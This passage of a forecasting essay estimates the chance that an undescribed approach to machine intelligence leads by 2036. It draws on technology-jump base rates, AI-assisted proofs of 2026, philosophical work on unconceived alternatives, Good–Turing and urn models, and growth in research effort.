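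Ten events were robust jumps of more than a century: the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and the superconductor of 1987.

The average trend had 0.001 such jumps a year, which gives a chance of about 1% over ten years. Among trends with at least one jump, the rate was 0.002 a year, or about 2% over ten years. AI Impacts (2015) calls the frequency a loose upper bound because the team deliberately chose trends where it expected jumps.

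The jumps tended to occur in trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. The sixteen trends of this kind had 4.6 jumps each on average, counting small and uncertain ones, compared with 0.7 for the rest. Six other trends measured how well a product did its main job, and none of them had a jump of more than a century. Epoch's index is more like those six. Jumps also tended to come when the rate of progress changed sharply. Of the fifteen trends with such changes, fourteen had at least one that coincided with a jump.

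Several jumps came from crossing a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the 1,600 miles. When one could, in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best passenger ship. Grace makes a similar point about missiles and says someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted that jump. This gives forecasters a reason to track a rival approach's separate strengths, such as how little data it needs, even while its overall score is far below the leader's.

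A jump on such a measure can happen without a new approach, and vice versa. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it was still a steamship. Penicillin was a new kind of treatment for syphilis, but the team found no jump in American deaths from the disease. AlexNet, the network that brought neural networks back into favour, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, so a forecaster waiting for a jump equal to a century of earlier progress would have missed the most important change of approach in the field's recent history. Of the ten large jumps, the Great Eastern, the Paris Gun and the bridge were mostly bigger or more powerful versions of familiar things. The first telegraph cable, the aeroplane, the nuclear bomb and the missile did the job in a new way, and the other three could be classed either way.

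A one-point lead over the best transformer would be enough for the three statements for 2036, so the 1% is probably too low for an architecture-level change. It may be a fairer comparison for a machine unlike anything yet described, though the team's choice of trends makes it too high as a general rate of jumps.

### The spread between the classes

The history of artificial intelligence is a closer comparison but has very few cases. Since 1956 the field has arguably changed its leading approach twice, when hand-written rules displaced early neural networks and when neural networks displaced their rivals after 2012. Two changes in seventy years is a rate of about 2.9% a year, which gives about a 25% chance of at least one change in ten years. But the second change was arguably a revival of neural networks. If we count only approaches that nobody had described in 1956 and that someone considers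 new in kind, there may be none.

| Comparison cases | Chance per year | Chance in ten years | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large jumps in technology | 0.1% | 1% | A jump need not be a new approach |
| Conjectures on Wikipedia | 0.59% | 6% | Mathematicians know what they are looking for |
| Changes of approach in AI | 2.9% | 25% | Two cases, one of them a revival |

The ordinary average of the three figures is about 11%, and the geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is about 5%. Either would fall if the forecaster added another class with few successes, and there is no rule for when to stop adding classes. "Between 1% and 25%, depending on the comparison" is less convenient than a single number, but it gives the reader more information. The range covers only the disagreement between these three classes, all of which describe research done by people.

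### When AI does the research

Mathematics is the best place to test whether the old rates still apply, because it has long lists of open problems and reliable ways to check answers. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems, from minor puzzles to deep questions. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes what happened when people started giving them to language models.

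The early results were mixed. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, announced that he and his friend Liam Price had used a model to solve Problem 333. Within hours someone found that Erdős had settled it himself in a paper from 1977. By 4 January they had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof. That month a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 problems that the site listed as open. Its model had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May another DeepMind team reported that its system had solved 9 of 353 open problems without human help, for a few hundred dollars each.

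OpenAI announced a more important result on 20 May 2026. In 1946, Erdős proposed a limit on how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a flat surface. An OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed this limit. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood said people had probably made less progress because they believed Erdős was right. The model used existing tools from another branch of mathematics. Within weeks, people had improved the result and used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

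Larger results followed. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, and Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians verified the disproof. On 8 September, according to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had settled a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He set the direction, and by his account Claude did much of the final work.

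The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities checked it with several independent programs and certified that it proves the standard statement (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the million-dollar prize, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. Someone adding the proof to AI Impacts' list could therefore date it to 2026 or, by Clay's rules, to late 2028 at the earliest.

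None of this is surprising if one looks only at how long a problem had been open. With a half-life of 117 years, about 37% of conjectures should last as long as the Riemann hypothesis did. But the old rate does not explain how many results came together. The Clay Institute chose seven prize problems in 2000, and six were still open at the start of 2026. At 0.59% a year each, the chance that researchers would solve at least two of the six in the same year was about 1 in 1,900. If both results stand, the old rate almost certainly no longer applies to famous problems with a precise statement. Forecasters on Metaculus also expected progress to be slower. According to thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, a week before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared they expected one around 2035.

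It is much less clear whether the rate of discovering new approaches to machine intelligence has changed as much. Lean can check a proof without human judgment, whereas testing a new learning method at full scale takes an expensive training run. Faster research will therefore probably help most with architectures, where two designs are easy to compare, and least with finding an approach that nobody knows how to describe.

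### The exponential time hypothesis

Another result from 2026 is closer to the discovery of a new approach, because the models' claimed result is an algorithm that many experts thought impossible. The algorithm solves a puzzle called 3-SAT, in which the goal is to determine whether *n* switches can be set so that every condition on a list holds. Each condition involves up to three switches and holds if at least one of them is in the position stated for it. Each switch can be on or off, so there are 2^*n* possible settings.

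In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which is that for some constant δ above zero, no algorithm can solve every case of 3-SAT in fewer than about 2^(δ*n*) steps. This is weaker than the claim, common in news reports, that a computer must try nearly every setting. Known algorithms need only about 1.31^*n* steps, which for 100 switches is about 5 × 10^11 instead of 10^30. If the hypothesis is true, the 1.31 could still be lowered, but not arbitrarily close to 1.

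Disproving the hypothesis requires algorithms that run in less than 2^(δ*n*) time for every positive δ. A running time of 2^√*n* would be enough. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* uses that formula as an illustration, noting that the announced algorithms have different running times and that 2^√*n* eventually outgrows every fixed power of *n*. An algorithm with that running time would therefore refute the hypothesis without settling whether P equals NP, and it could still be too slow to be useful.

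On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had disproved the hypothesis. According to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, both proofs dated from 16 October and were nearly identical. This suggests that the strongest models became able to disprove the hypothesis at about the same time, so the two proofs shouldn't count as independent discoveries when estimating a rate.

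Nobody had proved the hypothesis, but many researchers worked as though it were true. Anthropic estimated that more than 800 papers depend on it. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said about 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need re-examination. But Ryan Williams of MIT had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years. In an interview in The Standard (2026), he said he felt vindicated, while Paturi said he was surprised. A forecaster who counted the papers that assumed the hypothesis would have overestimated the evidence for it, because many of them only show what would follow if it were true.

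Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams are helping to organise an independent review at OpenAI's invitation. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that they are unpaid and that, according to Williams, they signed no confidentiality agreement. They wrote in an open letter that their participation does not certify the result. Both companies say they have checked their proofs in Lean. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* adds that OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper, though still enough to refute the hypothesis. No human had read all of the material when the companies announced the results. The independent review had not produced a verdict by early December, according to Eurasia Review, but two other researchers, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, had posted a separate argument against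 the hypothesis.

The disproof is therefore very likely correct, though less well established than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If it stands, it is good evidence that a much better algorithm can go undiscovered for decades while experts study the problem closely. But those experts had a known target, which researchers looking for a foundation-level approach mostly lack.

### Common errors with comparison cases

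People who look for comparison cases usually find successes, so their average time from idea to success leaves out the ideas that failed. News about mathematics has the same bias. DeepMind's nine solutions from May sound less impressive beside the 344 problems its system failed to solve. A forecaster needs that proportion, which is available because the team began with a list of open problems and reported how many it solved. A list made before the outcomes are known is much more useful than one assembled from memory afterwards.

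A subtler error is to choose the class after seeing what it implies. Someone who expects no change by 2036 will tend to compare a new approach with jumps in technology, which gives 1%, while someone who expects one soon will prefer the history of the field, which gives 25%. Both can point to real similarities. A forecaster can guard against this by writing down the classes and the reasons for choosing them before calculating anything, and then reporting every result. The calculation about the Clay problems may have the same flaw. The institute fixed its list in 2000, but there are many other lists of open problems, and this one attracts attention now because of what happened to it in 2026. The real probability of such a cluster is therefore higher than 1 in 1,900, though probably still low.

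A survival curve also describes a group under particular conditions, so it need not describe any one member or hold when conditions change. Even if the curve is exponential, individual conjectures may not all have the same constant chance of being solved. Suppose half of all conjectures are easy, with a 2% chance of being solved each year, and half are hard, with a 0.1% chance. After a century, about 87% of those still open are hard, and the average chance has fallen from about 1% to 0.34% a year, although no conjecture has become harder. Growth in the number of mathematicians could cancel that decline and leave a smooth exponential curve. The half-life of 117 years would then depend on how quickly the profession was growing, and would change if that growth rate changed or if machines were also used to solve conjectures.

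## Estimating how much nobody has thought of

AI Impacts could measure how long conjectures stay open because mathematicians had written them down. Nobody can list the approaches to machine intelligence that no one has thought of, but a forecaster still has to give them some probability. A forecaster who divides 100% between the transformer and its known rivals leaves nothing for an approach that nobody had described by the end of 2026.

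A forecaster who gives a hypothesis a probability of zero can never raise it using Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities. The rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%, so a zero stays zero. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, gives the example of physicists who had divided all their probability among nineteenth-century theories. They would have had to give Einstein's general relativity a probability of zero when he published it, and no observation could have raised it.

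### The catch-all hypothesis

In 1970 the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony suggested reserving some probability for a catch-all hypothesis that the truth is something nobody has described yet. When someone proposes a new theory, its probability is subtracted from the catch-all. The philosopher John Earman later called this "shaving off". If the catch-all is at 8% and a newly published approach seems to deserve 3%, the catch-all drops to 5% and the probabilities of the already known approaches stay the same.

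The probability of "something else" is hard to update, because nobody can say how likely new evidence would be if "something else" were true. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to a catch-all hypothesis, that an undescribed approach will lead in 2036, and then learns that transformers have had another year of rapid progress. She thinks such a year had a 50% chance if one of the described approaches will lead. If it had only a 5% chance under the catch-all, the catch-all falls to about 1%. If it had a 90% chance, perhaps because better transformers help people find their replacement, the catch-all rises to about 17%. She can't choose between 5% and 90% without knowing something about the undescribed approach.

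Shimony therefore refused to give the catch-all a number. Romanovskiy agrees that a starting probability is very hard to defend, and thinks it is even harder to say how likely the evidence would be if the catch-all were true.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, built a system called open-minded Bayesianism around this refusal. In their example, a food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each one for salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it does not. All five tests are positive. The chance of that is 0.01^5, or 10^−10, for a careful kitchen and 0.2^5, or 0.00032, for a careless one. If she thought the two equally likely beforehand, she should be more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen is careless.

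But five positives were very unlikely even for a careless kitchen, so she wonders whether the test strips were contaminated, which would make all five tests positive for certain. If she gives each of the three explanations a prior probability of one third and applies Bayes' rule again, contamination gets 99.97% and the careless kitchen 0.03%. Without collecting any new evidence, she now strongly favours an explanation she had not considered when she ran the tests.

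These percentages assume that one of the three explanations is true. In Wenmackers and Romeijn's system, the catch-all has an unspecified probability τ above zero, and the described hypotheses share the remaining 1 − τ. When a new hypothesis is described, it receives part of τ, and the catch-all keeps the rest, which is still unknown. The inspector can still compare contamination with a careless kitchen, because τ cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities.

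Leaving τ without a value also answers Earman's worry that the probability reserved for unknown theories would keep shrinking. If the catch-all starts at 8% and every new theory takes half of what is left, the fifth one gets only 0.25%. This can't happen to an amount that nobody has specified. But a forecaster who asks about an approach nobody has described wants to know τ, and Wenmackers and Romeijn can tell her only how to compare the approaches that have been described.

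It is also doubtful that the reserve should always shrink. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* points out that discovering a better theory that nobody had thought of may be evidence that more remain to be found, which is a reason to enlarge the reserve.

Wenmackers and Romeijn also keep the ratios between the old hypotheses fixed when they add a new one. Romanovskiy argues that this rule has exceptions, and there would probably be some in AI. For instance, if someone trained a large network well without gradient descent, that might improve the prospects of other networks relative to symbolic systems. Romanovskiy is sympathetic to Michael Strevens's proposal to set new starting probabilities and then reapply all the old evidence. This takes more work, but it suits a field where one discovery can affect several approaches.

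### What can be known about "something else"

Philosophers use the term "awareness growth" for coming to consider a possibility that had not occurred to you before. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, Chloé de Canson describes a person who receives a wrapped book and thinks it must be a novel or a collection of poems. The person might realise that either could be a paperback or a hardback, which divides both possibilities, or that poems can be in prose or verse, which divides only one. Or they might learn that short stories exist, a possibility that seems to lie outside both.

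Many philosophers treat the case of short stories as a special problem, because a person can separate out short stories only if they already have a catch-all possibility. De Canson argues that the three cases are alike. Someone who thinks the book might be a novel must also allow that it might not be, so "neither a novel nor poems" was among the possibilities from the beginning. Learning about short stories divides that possibility into "short stories" and "something else still", just as learning about prose poems divides "poems".

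She replies to Shimony's difficulty that people can know a good deal about a possibility without being able to describe it. If the friend who gave the book loves experimental literature, the book is probably neither a novel nor poems. A physicist who has read about many abandoned theories can reasonably expect a theory that nobody has yet stated to replace today's. Some possibilities that people can describe are harder to judge than ones they can't. Someone with no training in physics may have no idea how to divide the probability between two named theories, and still be fairly sure that neither is final.

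This seems right, and it helps a forecaster decide where to look for evidence. The book's owner learned only about the person who chose it. For machine intelligence, the equivalent evidence is the record of how often researchers have been surprised, and by what.

### Stanford's unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford has made the best-known argument from such a record. His argument concerns eliminative inference, in which scientists rule out all the explanations but one and accept that one. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, compares this to solving a murder in a secluded manor. If one of five people must have done it and four are innocent, the fifth is guilty. The reasoning works only if the list of suspects is complete, and Stanford argues that scientists' lists of possible explanations usually have not been.

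*Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) summarises the main examples in Stanford's 2006 book, which are three nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin thought that parents' features directly caused the matching features in their offspring, and did not consider that the same hereditary material might cause both. Francis Galton did not consider that the effect of one hereditary unit might depend on the others. August Weismann did not think of a way for specialised cells to keep a full copy of the hereditary information. Later biologists accepted all three of the ideas these men had missed. Stanford concludes that scientists today are probably missing serious alternatives too, so they should not fully believe a theory just because it has outlasted the rivals they could think of.

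One reply is that science explores more of the alternatives than it used to, because its communities are larger and better connected. In *Thinning the Jungle of “Unconceived Alternatives”*, Muntean (2022) attributes this view to Peter Godfrey-Smith. Stanford answered in 2015 that today's scientific communities are better at testing theories but worse at thinking of fundamentally new ones, because institutions have become more conservative. Both descriptions fit AI. The field has more researchers than ever, but its largest laboratories avoid risky designs.

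A stronger objection, from Ruhmkorff, is that Stanford chose his cases in a way that guaranteed the result. Stanford looked at theories that biologists have since replaced, and any theory replaced by a new idea had an alternative that its supporters missed. Ruhmkorff compares this to estimating how common tigers are without ever being able to say that a place has none. The three theories also concern the same subject, so at most one theory in any such series can be right, and Ruhmkorff thinks they amount to a single case. Other biologists also worked out fairly soon what Darwin, Galton and Weismann had missed as individuals.

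Ruhmkorff adds that the same history fits a world with few alternatives. Suppose there were only four plausible theories of heredity. Scientists could have missed each one until someone proposed it, and after three failures they would be left with the right one, so their past mistakes would be a reason for confidence. He doesn't claim that alternatives are in fact few, and he concedes that defenders of current theories still have to show that they are.

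Magnus partly defends Stanford. He prefers counting scientists who missed an alternative to counting false theories, because historians can at least identify the scientists. He also thinks we could expect scientific communities to miss alternatives even without a long record of their doing so. Researchers make progress by sharing assumptions and working out the details, and they would get nothing done if they surveyed every possibility first. But he would apply the argument one theory at a time, and only where scientists chose a theory by eliminating alternatives without good reason to think they had considered them all.

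He also points out that an idea can be a serious alternative at one time and not at another. In 1785 physicists had measured only objects that moved far too slowly to show the effects of relativity, so they would have been right to ignore the theory if someone had proposed it. The transformer probably wouldn't have been a serious alternative in 1985, when nobody had the computers or the data to train a large one. Some approaches may be missing today for the same reason, so forecasters shouldn't count every missing approach as one that researchers have overlooked.

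AI's history supports Stanford only partly. Researchers listing possible successors to the neural networks of 2012 could hardly have included the transformer. But the larger change in 2012 was the shift to neural networks, which revived an approach most researchers had dismissed. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, whom de Canson quotes, included in the catch-all both ideas people don't take seriously and ideas nobody has had. A forecaster should separate the two, because she can study existing work on a dismissed idea.

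### The no alternatives argument

Stanford treats a missing alternative as a sign that scientists have not thought hard enough. Other philosophers treat it as a sign that there may be none. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, show when a long and unsuccessful search for alternatives makes a theory more likely to be right, even though nobody has tested the theory itself. Their conditions are:

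- Someone who already knew how many alternatives there were would learn nothing more about the theory from the failed search.
- The number of alternatives is independent of how hard the problem is in other ways, such as the skill and equipment it takes.
- More alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and a harder problem never makes it less likely.
- More alternatives never make the theory more likely to be right.
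- For at least two possible numbers of alternatives, a larger number makes both a failed search and a correct theory less likely.

They also assume that nobody is certain that the number of alternatives is infinite. Let *T* mean that the theory is right, in the sense of fitting all past and future observations, and *F* that the search has failed. In the finite case, the proof comes down to this sum over all *i*, *j* and *k*:

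P(*T* and *F*) − P(*T*)P(*F*) = ½ Σ *dⱼyᵢyₖ*(*tᵢ* − *tₖ*)(*fᵢⱼ* − *fₖⱼ*)

Here *yᵢ* is the probability that there are *i* alternatives, *dⱼ* is the probability that the problem has difficulty *j*, *tᵢ* is the chance that the theory is right if there are *i* alternatives, and *fᵢⱼ* is the chance that the search fails if there are *i* alternatives and the difficulty is *j*. Neither bracket can be negative when *k* is larger than *i*, and neither can be positive when *k* is smaller, so their product is never negative. The last condition makes at least one term positive, so the failed search supports the theory.

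A failed search for rivals to neural networks may be only weak evidence that none exist, because rivals could exist but be too hard to find. Suppose a forecaster gives an even chance that no practical rival exists, and an even chance that any rivals would be hard to find. If rivals exist, the search so far had a 20% chance of missing easy ones and a 90% chance of missing hard ones. After the search fails, the probability that there are no rivals rises from 50% to about 65%, and the probability that the problem is hard rises from 50% to about 61%. If she had been 90% sure at the start that the problem was hard, the failure would have raised the probability of no rivals only to about 55%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that failing to find something is weak evidence against its existence when people expected to fail even if it existed.

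The failed search is better evidence against a discovery by the end of 2036 than against the existence of rivals. A discovery by then is impossible if no rivals exist and unlikely if they are well hidden, so the forecast depends less on which explanation is right. In the example that began with even chances, the probability that rivals exist and are easy to find falls from 25% to about 6%.

Dawid and colleagues let scientists decide what counts as a separate alternative. Particle physicists had argued since the 1980s that only the Higgs mechanism could explain their data. They were confident that they would find some version of it at the Large Hadron Collider, but not that any particular version was right. Similarly, an argument that neural networks have no alternatives would not support the transformer over other neural networks.

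### How hard anyone has searched

The no alternatives argument depends on researchers having searched long and hard. They have done so for some rivals to neural networks. Most of the field worked on other methods from about 1971 to 2012, and none of those methods is the leading approach today. That is reasonable evidence against them, at least in the forms people tried.

Past research effort is much weaker evidence against an approach nobody has described than against one already proposed, since most of that effort went into developing a few known ideas. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* lists signs that scientists may have exhausted the alternatives to a theory. The theory should have survived a long period of vigorous attempts to replace it, and funding should have been available for unpopular views. Neural networks have led for only about fourteen years, and the best-known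 people who want to replace today's systems, such as Yann LeCun and David Silver, would still use neural networks. Few researchers with large budgets are looking for a foundation-level change.

The argument would also have failed badly in 2005. Neural networks had trailed other methods for more than thirty years, and a forecaster could have concluded that they would never lead, but they took the lead seven years later. The evidence against them was better than any we have against an approach nobody has described, because researchers knew about neural networks and had tried them.

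### The Good–Turing estimate

Popper's argument rules out describing a future discovery, but we can still estimate how often discoveries are of a new kind. Alan Turing found a way to do this while breaking codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a naturalist has caught 50 butterflies, and five are the only ones of their species in the collection. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 5/50, or 10%. In general, the estimate is *N*₁/*N*, where *N* is the number of finds and *N*₁ is the number whose kind has appeared exactly once.

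To see why, imagine taking one butterfly out of the collection and treating it as the latest catch. It would have been a new species if none of the other 49 were the same species. This is true of five of the 50, so a tenth of the catches would have been new species.

The same result follows from algebra. If species *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of all butterflies, the chance of catching it exactly once in *N* tries is *Npᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)^(*N* − 1). Adding this up over all species and dividing by *N* gives Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)^(*N* − 1), which is the chance that catch number *N* is a species missing from the *N* − 1 before it. If the collection is large, the chance is almost the same for the next catch. The estimate doesn't require knowing how many species exist or what the missing ones look like.

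The list below applies this to AI. It is only an illustration, and someone else would choose different advances and divide them differently.

| Advance | Broad kinds | What was new | Main idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, 1958 | Neural network | Network design | Adjustable units |
| Rule-based expert systems, 1970s | Hand-written program | Rules | Rules |
| Backpropagation (a way to train several layers), 1986 | Neural network | Training method | Gradient descent |
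| Deep Blue, 1997 | Hand-written program | Search | Search |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Neural network | Network design | Gradient descent |
| Attention, 2014 | Neural network | Network design | Attention |
| Transformer, 2017 | Neural network | Network design | Attention |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | Neural network | Training method | Reinforcement learning |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | Neural network | Training method | Reinforcement learning |
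| Reasoning models, 2024 | Neural network | Training method | Reinforcement learning |

Grouped by what was new, the ten advances fall into four kinds, two of which (rules and search) contain only one advance each, so the estimated chance that the next advance is of a new kind is 2/10, or 20%. Grouped by main idea, they fall into six kinds, three of which contain only one advance, and the estimate is 30%. With only the two broad kinds, neither contains just one advance, and the estimate is 0%. If every advance counts as its own kind, the estimate is 100%.

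These estimates use the same history and differ only in how they label it. Biologists have fairly good reasons for saying that two butterflies belong to one species, but there is no agreed test for whether two advances in AI are of the same kind. This is the reference class problem, which the method seemed to avoid. A forecaster can reduce the problem by choosing groups that match the event she has already defined. For a foundation-level change, she should use the broad kinds, even though they give an estimate of zero.

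The method also assumes that discoveries are drawn at random from a fixed population. A list made from memory, like this one, leaves out many odd ideas that appeared once and failed, and including them would raise the estimate. With only ten entries, moving one advance to another group can change the result by 10 or 20 percentage points.

### Zabell's rule for new kinds

Laplace's rule avoids an overconfident estimate of zero for events that people can name in advance. For events they can't name, the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan suggested in 1838 that some probability should always go to kinds of events that nobody has seen yet. Sandy Zabell, a mathematician and philosopher, gave a deeper justification for this idea in *Predicting the Unpredictable* (1992).

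An urn shows how Zabell's rule works. It starts with a single black ball of weight θ. Each time someone draws a coloured ball, they put it back with another of the same colour, and each time they draw the black ball, they put it back with a ball of a completely new colour. Each coloured ball has weight 1. After *n* draws the coloured balls have a total weight of *n*, so the chance of a new colour is

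θ/(θ + *n*).

This is never zero, but it falls as the draws go on. Someone still has to choose θ, which does much the same job as Davidson's first-trial probability. One way is to pick the value at which the urn would be expected to produce as many colours as the list has kinds. In *n* draws the expected number is the sum of θ/(θ + *i*) for *i* from 0 to *n* − 1. For the ten advances this gives:

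| Grouping | Kinds | Good–Turing | θ | Zabell's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad kinds | 2 | 0% | 0.43 | 4% |
| What was new | 4 | 20% | 2.0 | 17% |
| Main idea | 6 | 30% | 5.4 | 35% |

For a foundation-level change, 4% is a more sensible estimate than zero, but it covers only the next advance, not the next ten years. Six advances on the list came between 2012 and 2026, or about four per decade. If four more came by the end of 2036, Zabell's rule would give about a 14% chance that at least one was neither a neural network nor a hand-written program. The chance that such an approach also took the lead would be lower, probably much lower, because most notable advances never lead the field. For example, no general-purpose system grew out of Deep Blue.

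Zabell's rule also assumes that a list of discoveries would be equally probable in any order. This is roughly true of butterflies but clearly false of AI, where later discoveries build on earlier ones. The transformer used attention, and reasoning models used the transformer.

### An urn in which each novelty makes others possible

Tria, Loreto, Servedio and Strogatz dropped that assumption in *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (2014). They built on the biologist Stuart Kauffman's idea of the adjacent possible, the set of things one step away from what already exists. In their urn model, each drawn ball goes back with ρ more of the same colour. The first time a colour is drawn, ν + 1 other balls also go in, each of a colour not yet in the urn. A discovery therefore creates new possibilities.

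Suppose the urn starts with one red and one blue ball, with ρ = 2 and ν = 1. The first draw is red, which is new, so the ball goes back with two more reds, a green and a yellow. The urn now holds three reds, a blue, a green and a yellow, and the chance that the next draw is new is 3/6, or 50%. If that draw is red again, two more reds go in and the chance of something new falls to 3/8, or 37.5%. If it is blue, two more blues and two more new colours go in, and the chance falls to 4/10, or 40%. A new colour is therefore more likely to come after another new colour than after a repeat.

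When ν is smaller than ρ, the number of different colours after *t* draws eventually grows in proportion to *t*^(ν/ρ). In this example it grows as the square root of *t*, so ten times as many draws produce about three times as many colours. Zabell's urn produces new colours much more slowly, since ten times as many draws add only about 2.3θ colours, however many there were before. Tria and colleagues compared their model with long records of people editing Wikipedia, listening to music online, tagging web pages and writing books. In all of these records, new things kept appearing at a slowly falling rate, and related novelties clustered together.

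The model fits the recent history of AI better than Zabell's. The transformer soon led to chatbots and then to reasoning models, neither of which could have come before it. But ten advances are far too few to estimate ν and ρ, so a forecaster can't use the model to get a probability for 2036.

There is reason to expect that most of the next new ideas will be close to the transformer, because most recent discoveries have been. A burst of new ideas in AI is therefore weak evidence that a fundamentally different approach is near. A machine unlike anything yet described may be several discoveries away. If so, the chance of inventing it in any given year would stay close to zero until someone made the last discovery it depends on. Before physicists discovered the neutron, for example, even a very good estimate of how often they found something new would not have shown that a nuclear chain reaction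 was about to become conceivable.

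## Adjusting for how many people and machines are searching, and where

Laplace's rule and Gott's formula count a year of research in 1970 the same as a year in 2026. But if the work going into AI has doubled every five years since 1970, researchers now do more than 2,000 times as much in a year as they did then, and half of all the work ever done on AI dates from after 2021. A forecaster who thinks discoveries depend on how much work is done should count work instead of years. The result depends on how much of that work is on alternatives to the current approach.

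### Counting effort instead of years

Gott's formula gives the chance of a discovery within *t* years as *t*/(*a* + *t*), which is the future years divided by all the years, past and future. The same division works for effort. Let *E* be all the effort so far, and suppose this total doubles every *D* years. In *t* years it will be *E*·2^(*t*/*D*), of which *E*·2^(*t*/*D*) − *E* is still to come. Dividing the part still to come by the whole gives

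1 − 2^(−*t*/*D*).

For the ten years to the end of 2036, the chance is 50% if total effort doubles every ten years, 75% if it doubles every five, and 90% if it doubles every three.

The choice of start date no longer matters, because *E* cancels. But the formula now gives the same chance of replacing the transformer as of replacing neural networks altogether, and one figure can hardly be right for both.

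Nobody has counted AI researchers well enough to settle *D*. Davidson found sources that implied growth of 3% to 21% a year. He preferred a count of peer-reviewed AI papers, which had grown by 11.4% a year over two decades. At that rate, effort doubles about every 6.4 years and the ten-year chance is 66%. The chance would be 26% with 3% growth and 85% with 21% growth.

Counting papers also leaves out computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) measures the growth of research effort by averaging the growth rates of human researchers, computing for experiments, and computing for AI systems that do research, each weighted by its share of spending. Laboratories don't publish these figures in enough detail, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose a laboratory spends half its budget on researchers, whose number grows by 10% a year, 40% on computing for experiments,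 which grows by 50%, and 10% on computing for AI researchers, which grows by 100%. Its effort grows by 5 + 20 + 10 = 35% a year and doubles in about 2.3 years, which would put the ten-year chance at 95%.

A 95% chance of a discovery that nobody can describe is not believable. The formula produces it because, like Gott's, it doesn't include an initial estimate of how hard the discovery is. Davidson's version does. He counted each 1% increase in total research as a trial, and set the first-trial probability by assuming that his figure of 1/300 a year was right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. AI has grown about 2.65 times as fast, so each year of AI research contains as many trials as 2.65 years in an ordinary field.

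The same adjustment applies to a machine unlike anything yet described. The seventy years from 1956 to the end of 2026 count as about 186 ordinary years, and the next ten years, to the end of 2036, count as about 26.5.

| First-trial probability | Counting years | Counting research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.5% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 2.2% |

Accounting for effort roughly doubles the lower estimates. The increase is smaller if 4.3% is too low for an ordinary field. When Davidson used 8.6% instead, his estimate for general AI by 2036 fell from 8% to 5.1%.

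### When most of the effort goes elsewhere

Most AI researchers are improving neural networks, but counting only the few who are looking for something else doesn't change 1 − 2^(−*t*/*D*) if they have always been the same share of the field. If 1% of the effort has always gone to alternatives, that effort doubles as often as the total, and the answer is still 75% for a doubling time of five years.

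The answer falls only if the share has fallen. Let *q* be the share of past effort that looked outside the current approach, and *s* the share of future effort that will. The chance becomes

*s*(2^(*t*/*D*) − 1) / [*s*(2^(*t*/*D*) − 1) + *q*].

At the foundation level, the share has probably fallen a lot, because most of the field worked on other methods until 2012. Suppose effort doubles every five years, all the work before 2012 looked outside neural networks, and 1% has done so since. The work before 2012 is then an eighth of the total so far, so *q* is about 13%. If 1% of the effort from now to the end of 2036 also looks outside, the chance is 18% instead of 75%. If the share is 5% rather than 1% in both periods, the chance is 47%, and if it is 0.1%, the chance is 2%.

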